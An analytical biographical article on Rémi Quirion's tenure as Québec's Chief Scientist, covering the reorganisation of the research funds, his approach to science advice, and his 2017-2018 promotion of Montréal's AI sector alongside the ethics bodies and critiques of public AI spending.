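# Rémi Quirion as Québec's Chief Scientist and his public statements on artificial intelligence

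## Quirion's career, his office and his view of science advice

Rémi Quirion is a Canadian neuroscientist who served as the first Chief Scientist of Québec, from 2011 to 2026. The Chief Scientist advises the province's economy minister and the rest of cabinet on scientific matters, and heads the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the province's research funding agency. Quirion's tenure coincided with Montréal's rise as a centre of artificial intelligence (AI) research, and he spoke publicly about the field's promise and its effects on society.

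Quirion earned his doctorate in pharmacology at the Université de Sherbrooke in 1980 and trained as a postdoctoral researcher at the National Institute of Mental Health in the United States. At McGill University in Montréal, he studied depression, suicide, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. He directed the research centre of the Douglas Institute, which specialises in mental health, from 1996 to 2011, and also became a vice-dean of McGill's medical faculty in April 2009, according to the Canadian Science Policy Centre (2022). *Rémi Quirion*, an official biography from the Fonds de recherche du Québec, lists more than 750 publications and ranks him among the most cited neuroscientists in the world.

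### Three terms and a late departure

According to McGill's news of the appointment, Québec created the post in 2011 through Bill 130, a wider law that abolished or reorganised a number of public bodies. Cabinet named Quirion by a decree of 4 July 2011, published in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2011), the government's official journal. Several biographies date his tenure from that month, but according to the Canadian Science Policy Conference, he took office on 1 September. That date fits the end of his first term on 31 August 2016.

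*Décret 521-2016* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2016), dated 15 June, renewed Quirion's term for five years, to 31 August 2021. An undated notice from the Chief Scientist's office reports a five-year renewal on "June 15". It must refer to the same decision, since it also announces his seat on David Naylor's federal panel reviewing support for fundamental science. Cabinet reappointed him for a third term of three years, from 1 September 2021 to 31 August 2024, by a decree of 16 June 2021 (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2021).

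After that, the official dates conflict. On 2 May 2025 Quirion announced that he would leave. In *Un apport remarquable à l'écosystème de recherche scientifique pendant quatorze ans* (2025), the Cabinet de la ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie put his departure in the autumn, "at the end of his third term". That was about a year after the end date in the 2021 decree. Either the Québec cabinet had extended his term, or he had stayed on under a contract clause that kept him in post until the government replaced or reappointed him.

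He did not leave that autumn either. In *Projet de règlement établissant le processus de sélection du scientifique en chef* (2025), Christine Fréchette, then economy minister, and her junior minister, Christopher Skeete, explained part of the difficulty to their cabinet colleagues on 6 August. A 2024 law required the government to set a selection process by regulation before it could appoint a Chief Scientist. The draft regulation had to remain open for 45 days before adoption. Only then could the call for candidates go out and a selection committee be formed to shortlist at least three people. The ministers considered a quicker route, by simple decree, but rejected it. They also noted that if the post fell vacant, the FRQ's board could name a temporary chief executive, but the law did not provide for a temporary scientific adviser.

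In his last annual report as Québec's Chief Scientist, for 2024-2025, Quirion wrote that spring 2026 would be the time to hand over the post. His successor, the ecological economist Jérôme Dupras of the Université du Québec en Outaouais, took office on 15 June 2026, according to the Chief Scientist's website.

### Control of the research funds

For most of Quirion's tenure, Québec had three research funds, one for health, one for natural sciences and engineering, and one for the social sciences, humanities and arts. Under the 2011 rules, he chaired all three boards, coordinated issues common to the funds and managed their staff, money and information. Each fund had its own scientific director, who worked under the Chief Scientist's authority, as one director's contract in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2011) shows. Under Quirion's 2021 contract, the government paid him C$230,091 a year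 as Chief Scientist and a further C$19,653 for chairing each fund, plus a fee for every meeting.

*Bill 44* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2024), in force from 1 June 2024, merged the three funds into a single FRQ with one board of 15 to 19 members. The Chief Scientist is now the agency's president and chief executive "by virtue of office" and sits on the board but does not chair it. Cabinet appointed Daniel Coderre, a former head of the research funder Génome Québec, as chair. In his 2023-2024 report (Chief Scientist of Québec, 2025), Quirion wrote that the changes brought the organisation into line with Québec's law on the governance of state-owned enterprises. In *Quebec streamlines FRQ research funding agency*, Lowey (2024) quotes him as hoping that the researchers the FRQ supports would work across disciplines and sectors more often.

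The agency needs the minister's approval for its yearly plan, the criteria it uses to judge applications, and the size of its grants. It must give most weight to projects that researchers propose themselves, and each of the three sectors should keep a stable share of the money.

Bill 44 also widened the advisory part of the job. Under the 2011 rules, Quirion advised one minister on the development of research and science. The new text adds scientific diplomacy and has the Chief Scientist advise the other members of cabinet on any scientific question that could inform policy. Quirion had already described growing ties with every ministry in 2017, before the law gave him this wider role. The Act requires the Chief Scientist to act with the necessary independence but also in accordance with a mandate from the minister, and it leaves the two of them to reconcile these requirements.

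### What he told the French parliament

Quirion described at length how he saw his job in Paris on 7 December 2017, when he spoke before the French parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices, a body of deputies and senators. The transcript is the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017). Most of his talk concerned how a scientist can be useful to a government, and he closed with some remarks on AI.

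Quirion's starting point was that an adviser provides evidence and recommendations and the politician decides. Ministers also have to weigh things other than scientific evidence, so the adviser needs to understand those and know how political decisions are made. By then, Quirion had worked with three governments and six ministers. He thought he had lasted in the role because of trust, which he had built more through phone calls and quick answers than through long reports. A minister who calls the Chief Scientist may have to decide within hours, which doesn't allow for the months of redrafting that academics are used to.

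To answer that quickly, he relied on the boards of the three funds, each with about fifteen members from different disciplines. He came close to saying that this speed had a drawback. He envied Britain, which had had a government science adviser for almost fifty years and also had a Royal Society able to study a question in depth. Canada's own Royal Society had been rather dormant, and the country did not yet have the ideal pairing of a quick adviser with a slow, thorough academy. Without such an academy, a minister in a hurry has to rely on what the adviser's network already knows.

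He also held that facts alone are not enough to make a case. Finance officials wanted figures, so the funds commissioned a study with the Québec arm of the consultancy KPMG on the economic returns of academic research. Members of the legislature wanted stories from their own ridings, on subjects such as a river's water quality or a mining project. At breakfasts in the National Assembly, two researchers at a time presented their work to members of all parties in four or five minutes each.

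The government accepted advice from Quirion and his colleagues in one case and rejected it in another. In the first, researchers had warned about the use of live bait fish in winter fishing, because the bait was often a highly invasive carp. Quirion and his colleagues proposed a ban to the ministry responsible for forests, wildlife and parks. The government adopted the ban, although it had some effect on sport-fishing tourism. The second case involved caribou migration in northern Québec, where a company planned to open up forest for logging. Quirion and his colleagues suggested that the company use an existing forest road instead of the routes it had planned. The government refused on economic grounds.

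Quirion offered the two cases as proof that elected officials must consider other things besides science, and he did not complain about the caribou decision. Both proposals cost somebody money, so an economic objection alone cannot explain why the bait ban passed and the caribou proposal failed. The caribou proposal was arguably the more accommodating of the two, since it would have moved the company's route and left the logging alone. The bait ban may have passed because its cost was spread over many anglers and businesses, while the cost of the detour fell on a single company with plans already drawn up. Quirion gave no figures for either case and did not say what had decided the outcomes. The examples support his claim that evidence is one input among several, but they give little idea of how much it influences decisions.

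Senator Michel Amiel asked whether he picked a side in harder cases, such as the weedkiller glyphosate, on which international and European expert bodies had reached conflicting conclusions. Quirion answered that on controversial subjects he consulted his networks, usually gave a nuanced opinion and left the final choice to the politicians. The government sometimes published these opinions. When it does not, people outside government cannot compare his advice with the minister's decision.

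### One adviser who is also the funder

Quirion told the same hearing that Québec's government had wanted the post partly so that it could call one person instead of a dozen. He thought the arrangement might also reduce lobbying, since fewer interest groups would go to the minister to plead for their own field, but he had no data on this. A little later, he said that the David Suzuki Foundation, an environmental group, had asked for his support in banning various chemicals, which suggests that some groups lobby the chief scientist instead.

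Senator Gérard Longuet, who was presiding, said that choosing a single person was a risk but also a solution, because that person becomes a professional at the task and gains authority with time. Quirion's case fits the second point. He was not tied to any one government, so he could outlast several, and he contrasted this with the American president's science adviser, who comes and goes with the president. But his contracts gave him less protection than this contrast suggests. The government could end his engagement at any time on three months' notice, and cabinet renewed him on the recommendation of the economy minister he advised.

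Quirion's double role, advising the minister of economic development and presiding over all three research funds, drew criticism almost as soon as he took office. *Le Devoir* published an open letter from two Québec academics on 6 October 2011, the day of his first public speech in the post. In *Lettre ouverte au scientifique en chef du Québec*, Piron and Bernatchez (2011) objected that he had chosen the Montréal chamber of commerce as his first audience, and that his first press release mentioned competition and competitiveness but never the common good. They asked whether he would be the ministry's agent, promoting science in the service of business, or would defend public research. Dozens of colleagues also signed the letter.

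A speaking engagement and a press release are weak evidence for such a serious charge, and some later facts count against it. Quirion put the share of basic research in the funds' budgets at about 80 per cent in 2017, and committees of fellow researchers decided who received grants. The structural worry is harder to dismiss, because a Chief Scientist who advises the minister on how much to spend on research is advising on his own agency's budget. At the Paris hearing, Quirion reported with evident satisfaction that, after years of hard work, the government had agreed to raise the funds' budgets by 20 per cent a year for five years. That is not improper, and research budgets need advocates, but a minister would be wise to get a second opinion from someone who does not stand to receive the money. Researchers may also hesitate to publicly contradict an adviser whose agency funds their work,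 a pressure that peer review of grants reduces but does not remove.

Cédric Villani, the mathematician and deputy who was then preparing France's AI strategy, praised this concentration of roles for combining trust, a long appointment and real influence over funds and policy. He said France had nothing like it and that he believed its own strategic research council had not met for two years. Unlike Québec's chief scientist, Canada's federal chief science adviser does not run the granting councils, as Fréchette and Skeete noted in their 2025 memo.

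Until the 2024 merger, the law had each fund's board evaluate the Chief Scientist ahead of a renewal, and Quirion chaired all three boards. The merger corrected that one weakness by giving the single board a separate chair. The board evaluates only how the Chief Scientist runs the FRQ, not the quality of the advice, and the Act still makes one person both adviser and funder.

### More advisers, in more places

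Quirion put much effort into increasing the number of science advisers at home and abroad, an obvious remedy if depending on one adviser is a risk. He worked with Peter Gluckman, the chief science adviser of New Zealand, and a few others to found what became the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), which brings together people who advise governments. By his own account, he was still its only French speaker in 2017. He was trying to draw in francophone Africa, and the network had held its first summer school in the field in Dakar a few months earlier. He became president in September 2021. The Science Forum South Africa's *Rémi Quirion* (2025) reports that INGSA has more than five thousand members in over a hundred countries. Under his presidency, the network held its first conference in Africa, in Kigali in May 2024, and opened a European chapter in March 2025. A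 French-language division is based at the Université Laval in Québec City.

Within Québec, Quirion published an open letter in 2021 calling for municipal science advice, and by 2025 about a dozen municipalities and municipal bodies had advisers. These municipalities include Mirabel, Sorel-Tracy and the small community of Deschambault-Grondines. Gatineau set up an outside advisory board with its local university, and the municipal advisers formed a coordinating group, which first met in May 2024. Quirion justified the scheme by arguing that global problems take shape in streets and communities, where local officials have to deal with them.

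The FRQ also began to place scientists inside the administration. With the Conseil du Trésor, which oversees government spending, it lets ministries host someone with a doctorate for a year to work on complex files. In 2024-2025, eight scientists in residence joined the National Assembly and ministries that included health, education, agriculture and environment. A sister programme, which started in spring 2025, offers residencies in thirteen of Québec's delegations abroad, from Dakar to Tokyo. Scientists in residence can spend more time on a file and work more closely with officials than a Chief Scientist advising by telephone, and they make ministries less reliant on one person's contacts. The FRQ is a partner in the scheme, so the research funder keeps its role in science advice.

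Most of the available figures count appointments and attendance. A forum that Quirion's office set up in 2023 to connect researchers and officials drew nearly 3,600 people to 18 webinars in 2024-2025, and 89 per cent of them came from the Québec public service. Evidence on whether any of this changes decisions came more slowly. In November 2024, the forum published a first study, by the public administration school ÉNAP, of how Québec's civil servants use research. It planned to study the effects of the more promising methods in a second phase in autumn 2025.

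## The case he made for AI in 2017 and 2018

Quirion's remarks on AI at the Paris hearing fill only two paragraphs of the transcript. Over the next six months he expanded on them in a newspaper article with Cédric Villani and a conference talk in Liège, Belgium. In the 2017-2018 annual report of the Chief Scientist of Québec (2018), he called AI "without a doubt" the topic of the year.

### The Montréal boom

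Montréal's place in AI rested largely on the research group of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Bengio worked on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and drove the AI boom of the 2010s. *Canada's AI explosion* (McBride, Mouallem and Semeniuk, 2018) named him as one of three people credited with founding the field, along with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, and ranked both cities among the world's fastest-growing AI hubs.

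Companies followed the researchers to Montréal. Hugo Larochelle, who led Google's AI research there, said years later that the city's concentration of experts had attracted the company, according to Dawn's *Canadian research hub spearheads global AI ethics debate* (2023). Quirion had given the French parliamentarians much the same explanation, telling them that Bengio's team had caught the attention of Google, Amazon and Facebook and had led to start-ups such as Mila and Element AI. Element AI was a start-up, but Mila is a research institute with roots in the universities. Quirion grouped the two together again on a Liège slide about start-ups, which gives some idea of how closely professors, public institutes and companies worked together in Montréal.

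In Liège, on 31 May 2018, Quirion put figures on the boom. His slides, *Les impacts de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (Quirion, 2018), valued recent AI developments in Montréal at more than C$2 billion. He credited the figures to IVADO, an AI institute in the city that was itself one of the main recipients. These were the principal sums he listed:

| Who paid | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
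| Federal research fund, 2016 | C$93.6 million, plus C$140.4 million from industry | IVADO |
| Québec government, 2017 | C$100 million over five years | An AI cluster |
| Public funding for three AI centres across Canada, 2017 | C$41 million of C$102 million | Mila |
| Federal government, 2018 | C$250 million, or more than C$1 billion with private money | Scale.ai, an AI and supply-chain "supercluster" of companies and researchers |
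| Investors, 2017 | C$137.5 million | Element AI |
| Thales, 2017 | C$25 million | A laboratory working with Mila |
| Facebook, 2017 | C$7 million | A laboratory under Joelle Pineau of McGill |
| Microsoft | C$7 million over five years | Research at the Université de Montréal and McGill |
| Google, 2016 | C$4.5 million over three years | Mila |
| FRQ | C$3.5 million | AI research |

These sums come to about C$1.56 billion if Scale.ai is counted as C$1 billion. Quirion's slide also showed the entire federal supercluster budget of C$950 million. Adding that would bring the total above C$2 billion, but the budget was divided among five clusters, and Scale.ai's share would be counted twice. Some of the gap may be investments for which he gave no amount, such as Microsoft's purchase of the start-up Maluuba. "More than C$2 billion" is best read as a promotional figure, because it mixes grants,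 venture capital and promises of future spending, and some of the money was for projects well beyond Montréal.

The FRQ's contribution was tiny compared with the others and with the agency's 2018-2019 budget of C$240 million. The two governments and the companies made the large decisions. Judging by these figures, Quirion's part in the boom was mainly to explain and defend it.

### Why Québec should invest, and how it could stand out

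Quirion never set out his argument in one place, but its parts fit together well. Québec has a little over eight million people and cannot hope to outspend the United States or China across the whole of AI. In 2017, however, it had a group of researchers who were already leaders in the method that mattered most, an advantage that money cannot quickly buy. The companies had come for those researchers and the students around them, and would have much less reason to stay if those people left. Public investment was therefore a way to keep a rare advantage that rivals were trying to take away.

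In their article, which Le Devoir (2018) published on 14 March, Quirion and Villani acknowledged that Québec's investments were large but that the competition was very strong. They wrote that Silicon Valley, South Korea, China and England were investing massively.

The second half of Quirion's argument concerned ethics. He wrote in his annual report that Québec stood out for its scientific expertise in AI and for its ethical and social concerns about how people develop and apply it. He had used almost the same words in a March 2018 press release, CNW's *Le Québec jette les bases d'un observatoire mondial sur les impacts sociétaux*. A small place with strong researchers could make a name for itself by studying the effects of AI while the technology and the rules were still taking shape. Québec had begun to do so with the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, and with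 plans for an observatory and a world AI organization.

At the Paris hearing, Villani said that Québec's image had mattered a great deal in attracting money. He said, admitting that it was a caricature, that the province looked as free as the United States and as ethical as Europe. In their article, he and Quirion went further, citing Québec as proof that ethics and trust are "absolutely compatible" with spectacular economic growth.

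The timing weakens that proof. The forum that launched the Montréal Declaration took place on 2 and 3 November 2017. By then IVADO had its grant, Element AI had its investors, and Google and Facebook had opened their laboratories. Of the large sums on Quirion's list, only the money for Scale.ai came later. The declaration was also still a draft in the spring of 2018, so no company had yet had to give anything up for it. Québec's experience by then showed that investors do not leave a place because people there talk about ethics, but not whether they would stay if ethical principles ruled out something profitable.

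### The articles with Villani and Bernstein

The *Le Devoir* article followed a round table on AI on 8 March at the French start-up Snips, during Premier Philippe Couillard's visit to France. Quirion and Villani opened the article with three examples of AI: a voice assistant that runs household devices, a fast diagnosis drawn from huge numbers of medical images, and a driverless car on a nearby street. They then wrote that AI had extraordinary potential for the economy and living conditions but also "a more worrying side" for jobs, security, democracy, ethics and privacy. Quirion reused that sentence almost word for word in Liège.

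The article describes Québec as a success that needs defending and French research as under serious threat from rich, well-run American corporate laboratories. It presents Québec as a natural ally for France because they share a language and an attachment to the public good.

In the closing paragraphs they asked the state to support basic research in AI and encourage the resulting technology, "without forgetting social innovation". By this they meant new practices, programmes and public policies that would help people adopt AI and adapt to it, calm their fears and spread the benefits as widely as possible. This gives social policy the fairly modest role of helping society adopt AI on good terms. They did not discuss cases in which society might prefer to do without it.

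Quirion's second article appeared in *La Presse* on 28 April 2018. He wrote it with Alan Bernstein, president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which ran the federal government's AI strategy. According to the annual report, Quirion wrote both articles "to better understand Québec's position with regard to AI".

He and Bernstein had been appearing together for some months. Bernstein gave the keynote at a session on AI and discovery science on 1 November 2017, and the programme in the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Artificial Intelligence and Discovery Science* (2017) lists Quirion among the speakers. In mid-April 2018, CIFAR held a dinner in Montréal for close to a hundred people from universities, government and business. Quirion, Bengio and Pineau then sat on a panel with the theme "CIFAR & Quebec: An AI Success Story" (Bernstein, 2018).

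### Talent, universities and workers

In Paris and again in Liège, Quirion began his list of difficulties with finding and keeping good people. He told the French parliamentarians that Element AI was hiring ten people a week with doctoral-level training, the great majority of them from outside Canada. Montréal had to compete for them with San Francisco, Boston and Seattle, and he called that competition ferocious.

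Quirion also worried about the universities, because companies were making students such strong offers that some were tempted to leave before finishing their degrees. This could eventually hurt the companies too, since they depended on the universities to train the people they hired. In Paris he offered no remedy and said only that Québec would have to work out how best to adapt. In Liège in May, he called for the universities to avoid an exodus to the private sector through partnerships that were viable for both sides.

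His own slides show what such a partnership could look like. Quirion pictured Bengio, Pineau, Doina Precup and Larochelle as Québec's AI "stars". He introduced Pineau and Precup as McGill professors, but elsewhere he listed Pineau as the head of Facebook's Montréal laboratory and Precup as the head of DeepMind's. Larochelle was at Google Brain. Three of the four worked for large American technology companies or their subsidiaries. Joint posts of this kind kept two prominent professors at a university in Montréal, which is better than losing them to California. But they also left the province with fewer leading experts who had no stake in the companies, and a government that wants to regulate AI needs such experts.

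Quirion's third concern in Paris was how AI would change society. He expected it to alter working methods considerably in law, public security and health, and concluded that Québec had to prepare the next generation of workers. In Liège he asked what the labour market would look like in ten years. He gave no forecast of how many jobs would change or disappear and no plan for training, whereas on recruitment he gave a hiring rate and a list of rival cities.

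### Bias, democracy and the Cambridge Analytica affair

Quirion gave his widest list of possible harms in the Liège talk. He asked what logic and values lay behind the algorithms used in transport. He raised the issue of bias linked to gender, ethnic origin and age, and warned of a social divide over AI between countries, groups within a society and individuals.

His warning about the gap between countries is in tension with his hopes for recruitment, though he does not connect the two in the slides. If Montréal's companies drew most of their doctoral-level staff from abroad, some of those people presumably came from countries with fewer AI researchers to spare. Québec's success could therefore widen the gap.

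The only example he discussed in detail was the Cambridge Analytica affair, which had broken in March 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had acquired Facebook users' personal data to target voters. Most of those users had never agreed to share it. Quirion put the number of people affected at 75 million. He presented the case as an unwanted effect of AI and a sign of what the technology could do to democracy, and said it called for vigilance and ethical limits on how people develop and use AI.

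The affair was an effective example for a general audience because it was widely known and involved two of his worries, privacy and democracy. It is weaker as evidence about AI. The breach resulted from lax rules on data sharing, and a company could have misused the data with fairly ordinary statistics. It is also doubtful how far the profiling changed anyone's vote. The affair supports a case for stronger data protection more directly than a case for governing AI, although Quirion's title did cover both "AI and digital technology".

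### Promoter and critic at once

Quirion wanted AI to grow, but he also wanted its effects watched. His Liège talk has about as many slides on harms and governance as on the AI boom. In an undated interview with In Vivo, given after a 2017 visit to Switzerland, he said that 20 per cent of the research budget went to major challenges, including "the impact of artificial intelligence on society", climate change and ageing. As a funder, he therefore described the study of AI's effects as a priority, while the large sums for building the technology came from elsewhere.

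Québec had also begun using its concern for ethics to promote its AI sector. A reputation for responsibility helps to attract investors and staff only as long as it reassures them, so an official who relies on it has less reason to publicise a finding that a product is harmful or that a public investment was a mistake. On 13 June 2018 the FRQ organised a session on the societal impacts of AI at the Conference of Montréal, a large business and policy gathering. Its partners were IVADO, Mila and Scale.ai, all beneficiaries of public AI money. Quirion opened the session, and the annual report lists three speakers: Bengio, Sylvain Duranton of the consultancy BCG Gamma and Abhay Parasnis of the software company Adobe. They may well have been critical, but none of them came from a group likely to be harmed by AI.

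Quirion's proposals were also less strict than some of his earlier advice, such as the ban on live bait fish. On AI he called for research, public dialogue, ethical limits and new institutions, but he did not name a use of AI that Québec should refuse or a condition that companies should meet in return for public money. This was understandable in 2018, because researchers knew much less about the harms of AI than about those of invasive carp. But it meant that he never had to reconcile his warnings about AI with his promotion of it.

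Nearly all the harms he described come from how people build and use AI, or from unequal access to it. His remarks in Paris, the article with Villani, the 2017-2018 annual report and the Liège slides do not mention the possibility that humans might lose control of AI systems. He includes "security" in his lists of worries but doesn't explain it. His question about transport algorithms comes closest to the subject, but it concerns the values that designers build into a system. Slides leave out most of what a speaker says, so he may have said more in Liège.

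According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Senator Longuet introduced the second half of the Paris hearing, on Villani's AI mission, by describing public concerns. These ranged from big technology companies' power over social life to transhumanism, the idea of using technology to go beyond human limits. Quirion said the subject interested him very much, but he had to leave for a meeting at the OECD.

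## The bodies he promoted to govern AI, and the criticism of Québec's AI spending

In Liège, Quirion presented three initiatives as Québec's response to the risks of AI: a declaration of principles led by the Université de Montréal, an observatory set up by his own agency, and a world organization funded by the Québec government.

### The 2017 forum and the Montréal Declaration

The Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence launched the Declaration in November 2017 at Montréal's convention centre. On his slides, Quirion named the Université de Montréal as the organiser, "in collaboration with" the FRQ and the convention centre, and reported nearly 400 participants. In his 2017-2018 report as Chief Scientist of Québec, he listed the FRQ first among the hosts and reported more than 400 participants.

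The slides probably give the fairer picture, at least of the Declaration. The university's research office coordinated the work on it, according to the contact details in a March 2018 press release from CNW. The draft was based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. By the end of May 2018, the organisers had held more than 20 public meetings on it in places such as cafés, museums and classrooms, and they completed the text that December. Quirion helped to host and publicise the process, and he did not claim in either of his accounts to have written any of the Declaration.

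Few people would object to any of the seven values, so the Declaration's effect depends largely on what happens when a company or a ministry ignores one. *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle*, a review by Obvia, the observatory that Quirion's agency later created, warns that ethics frameworks in general can remain symbolic or make bad practices look better if they lack common rules, training and some way of holding people to account. In Université Laval's *Phare de réflexion sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), Obvia's first director, Lyse Langlois, said that the Declaration would guide the observatory's thinking and research.

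### Obvia

The observatory was much more Quirion's project. He wrote in his annual report that the FRQ "launched the idea", and the agency then took it through each stage. On 27 March 2018 (his slides misprint the year as 2017), the FRQ and the Université de Montréal held a workshop for nearly 100 people from universities, ministries, civil society and the AI sector. They discussed what the observatory should do, who should govern it and how to pay for it.

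The press release on the workshop quotes only Quirion and Marie-Josée Hébert, a vice-rector of the Université de Montréal. She argued that AI would need the thinking of social scientists if it was to benefit society, and that the observatory would help to "give us confidence in the future". Hébert also sat on the committee then advising the government on its AI investments, so the people planning to study AI's effects overlapped from the start with those planning its growth.

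On 4 May 2018, Quirion, the FRQ and the economy ministry issued a call for proposals for a body that would monitor developments, do research, train people, inform public policy and maintain a dialogue with citizens. The body was also to "accompany" Québec's AI innovation ecosystem on social questions, an ambiguous task that could mean warning the industry or supporting it.

Université Laval, in Québec City, led the winning bid. According to the university's *L'Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2018), the FRQ gave C$7.5 million over five years, and about 160 researchers were to take part under Langlois, a professor of industrial relations who also directed an institute of applied ethics. They would study the effects of AI on people, organisations and communities, propose solutions and advise decision-makers. Choosing Laval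 put the observatory's leadership outside the Montréal institutions that received most of the AI money.

Quirion announced the result on 3 December 2018 at a forum of nearly 200 people. He predicted that Obvia would be a "crossroads of ideas" and an indispensable guide for public policy, according to the 2018-2019 report of the Scientifique en chef du Québec (2019). On 27 March 2019, Langlois and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, who directed a research centre on organisations, spoke at one of his breakfasts for legislators. In the programme booklet from the Scientifique en chef du Québec (2019), he told the members that the FRQ's support would help everyone benefit from the advances AI promised. Bengio, the best-known builder of AI in Québec, was the guest at the next breakfast, on 5 June, so legislators heard first from people who studied AI's effects. Both breakfasts took place after the finance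 minister had tabled a budget with C$329.3 million for AI, six days before the first.

The FRQ later doubled its support, to C$15 million for 2023 to 2028. Quirion attended the launch of this second phase, where, according to Obvia, then economy minister Pierre Fitzgibbon said its work would "certainly equip public decision-makers on AI governance issues". Obvia now has 23 member institutions, according to its *Our mission*, and more than 300 researchers. Its 2026 review of AI's societal impacts covers seven areas, including health, work, education, law and the environment. Obvia also made a submission to the federal consultation on national AI priorities in October 2025.

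Obvia (2026) describes its research as independent. The FRQ answers to the economy minister, who also promotes the AI industry, so that independence depends on academic freedom and on the FRQ not interfering with researchers after funding them. Obvia has at least sounded sceptical in *Participation citoyenne et gouvernance inclusive de l'IA* (2025), which attributes the spread of AI projects in Québec's public services to the many promises people attach to the technology, such as efficiency and savings at a time of tight budgets.

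### The world AI organization

Premier Philippe Couillard announced the third initiative in Paris in March 2018. On 21 March, cabinet authorised the minister of international relations to grant up to C$5 million to Montréal International, a non-profit group that attracts international bodies to the city. According to the decree in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2018), the money was to create the "Organisation mondiale de l'intelligence artificielle" (OMIA) and establish its seat in Montréal. Member states would use it to reach a consensus on norms and practices for AI. The government also wanted to confirm Montréal's standing as an international AI hub.

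None of this money came from the FRQ. Quirion's role was to explain the plan abroad and fit his own project to it. He named both bodies in the title of his Liège talk and said the observatory would complement the world organization.

The organization did not take the form Québec had proposed. In *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019), Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, the federal industry department, announced a Montréal centre of expertise for what became the Global Partnership on AI. Ottawa promised up to C$10 million over five years, on top of the C$5 million Québec had already given Montréal International. By then the two governments said Québec's grant was for "creating or attracting" an international AI organization, a looser aim than founding a world body.

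Canada and France started the Partnership separately from Québec's plan. They had been working on it since June 2018, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced its mandate that December under another name, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Québec then put its money and its ambition for Montréal into the project.

Fifteen founding members launched the Partnership on 15 June 2020, and the Montréal centre, known as CEIMIA, opened the same day. *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* (2020), a release from the same federal department, describes how roles were divided. The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosts the secretariat. CEIMIA supports work on responsible AI and data governance, while a sister centre in Paris handles the future of work and commercialisation. Québec has no seat of its own but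 takes part through Canada's delegation, where it can recommend experts and put forward scientific views.

Neither release mentions Quirion, but both list Obvia among the bodies that would work with the centre, so his influence on the centre came through the observatory. CEIMIA was still active in November 2026, when IVADO (2026) announced that the two institutes and Future Earth Canada had proposed 48 good practices for buying AI responsibly.

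### A small network of advisers and beneficiaries

While these bodies took shape, Maxime Colleret and Yves Gingras of the Université du Québec à Montréal were studying government spending on AI. Colleret was a doctoral candidate, and Gingras is a history professor who has written widely on science policy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, Colleret and Gingras (2020) argued that governments had accepted promises of world leadership too easily. In their view, Québec had made the same mistake with biotechnology in the 1980s and nanotechnology around 2000.

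They first added up the public money announced for AI in Québec since 2016 and reached C$960.3 million. More than half was for IVADO, its technology-transfer arm IVADO Labs, Mila and Scale AI. The total is broad, since it includes loans and a C$99 million investment in Element AI by the Caisse de dépôt, which manages Quebecers' pension savings. Even so, it is close to the governments' own figure of nearly C$1 billion in public funding for Montréal's AI sector, given in the federal release of September 2019.

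Next they collected the names of people on the boards of the main AI organizations and on the governments' advisory committees as of September 2019. They entered the names in Gephi, a program for drawing networks, and linked any two people who sat on the same body. Bengio had links to 77 of the 88 people in the network. Hélène Desmarais, a businesswoman who chaired or co-chaired several of the boards, and Martha Crago, a McGill vice-principal, followed with 43 each.

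Such a map shows who could talk to whom but not who persuaded whom, and a seat on one large board produces many links at once. The paper's history of a single committee is better evidence. CNW's *100 millions de dollars pour la création de la grappe québécoise* (2017) reports that the Québec government set up a steering committee in May 2017 to plan its C$100 million AI cluster. Its co-chairs were Guy Breton, the rector of the Université de Montréal, and Pierre Boivin, head of the investment company Claridge. In 2018 the committee recommended that the government give C$80 million to Mila. Breton's university was one of Mila's founders, and Boivin had chaired Mila's board since July 2017.

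Colleret and Gingras call Boivin "an influential and interested advisor". He had earlier sat on a council of business leaders that urged the government to back AI. Claridge invests in technology and part-owned the building that Microsoft moved its Montréal AI laboratory into in 2018. Colleret and Gingras stress that none of this broke the law, but they think it gave the appearance of a conflict of interest and that the committee behaved more like an interest group than a panel of impartial experts.

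They also found it hard to learn how the new organizations used public money. In 2020, only one of the three non-profits, Mila, had filed accounts with the federal registry; IVADO Labs and Scale AI had not. Mila's accounts for the year to March 2019 listed about C$14.5 million from governments and less than C$0.5 million from industry sponsorships and research contracts. The economy ministry had received documents from the other two but refused to release them, saying they contained strategic commercial information.

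In 2017 few people in Québec knew deep learning well, and most of them already worked with the institutes that stood to gain. A panel with no such ties might have been ignorant of the subject. That explains why the government needed to hear from Mila, but not why Mila's chairman had to lead the committee or why the government could not ask outsiders to review the recommendations.

The critics were less accurate in predicting that enthusiasm for AI would fade as it had for nanotechnology. They also criticised Québec for concentrating on deep learning, which they saw as one branch of AI among many. Deep learning went on to produce generative AI, so Québec had picked the right method, but the province did not necessarily get good value for its money. Element AI received about C$132 million from the Caisse and the Québec government in September 2019. Its owners sold it to the American company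 ServiceNow in November 2020 for well under half its estimated value at the time of that investment.

### How far the criticism reaches Quirion

The text of *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec* does not mention Quirion, and he was neither a member nor an observer of the steering committee. His agency also controlled little of the money. The C$3.5 million on his slides equalled 3.5 per cent of what Québec had promised for the AI cluster. In April 2019 the FRQ and IVADO named the holders of three research chairs on diversity and equity in data science, worth C$500,000 each over five years. The chairs bring the total to C$5 million, if they were not already part of the earlier sum.

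Obvia's first grant brings the total to C$12.5 million, about 1.3 per cent of Colleret and Gingras's figure. They listed the three chairs but not Obvia, perhaps because they were counting money for developing AI. The FRQ spent more on studying AI's effects than on the other two items together.

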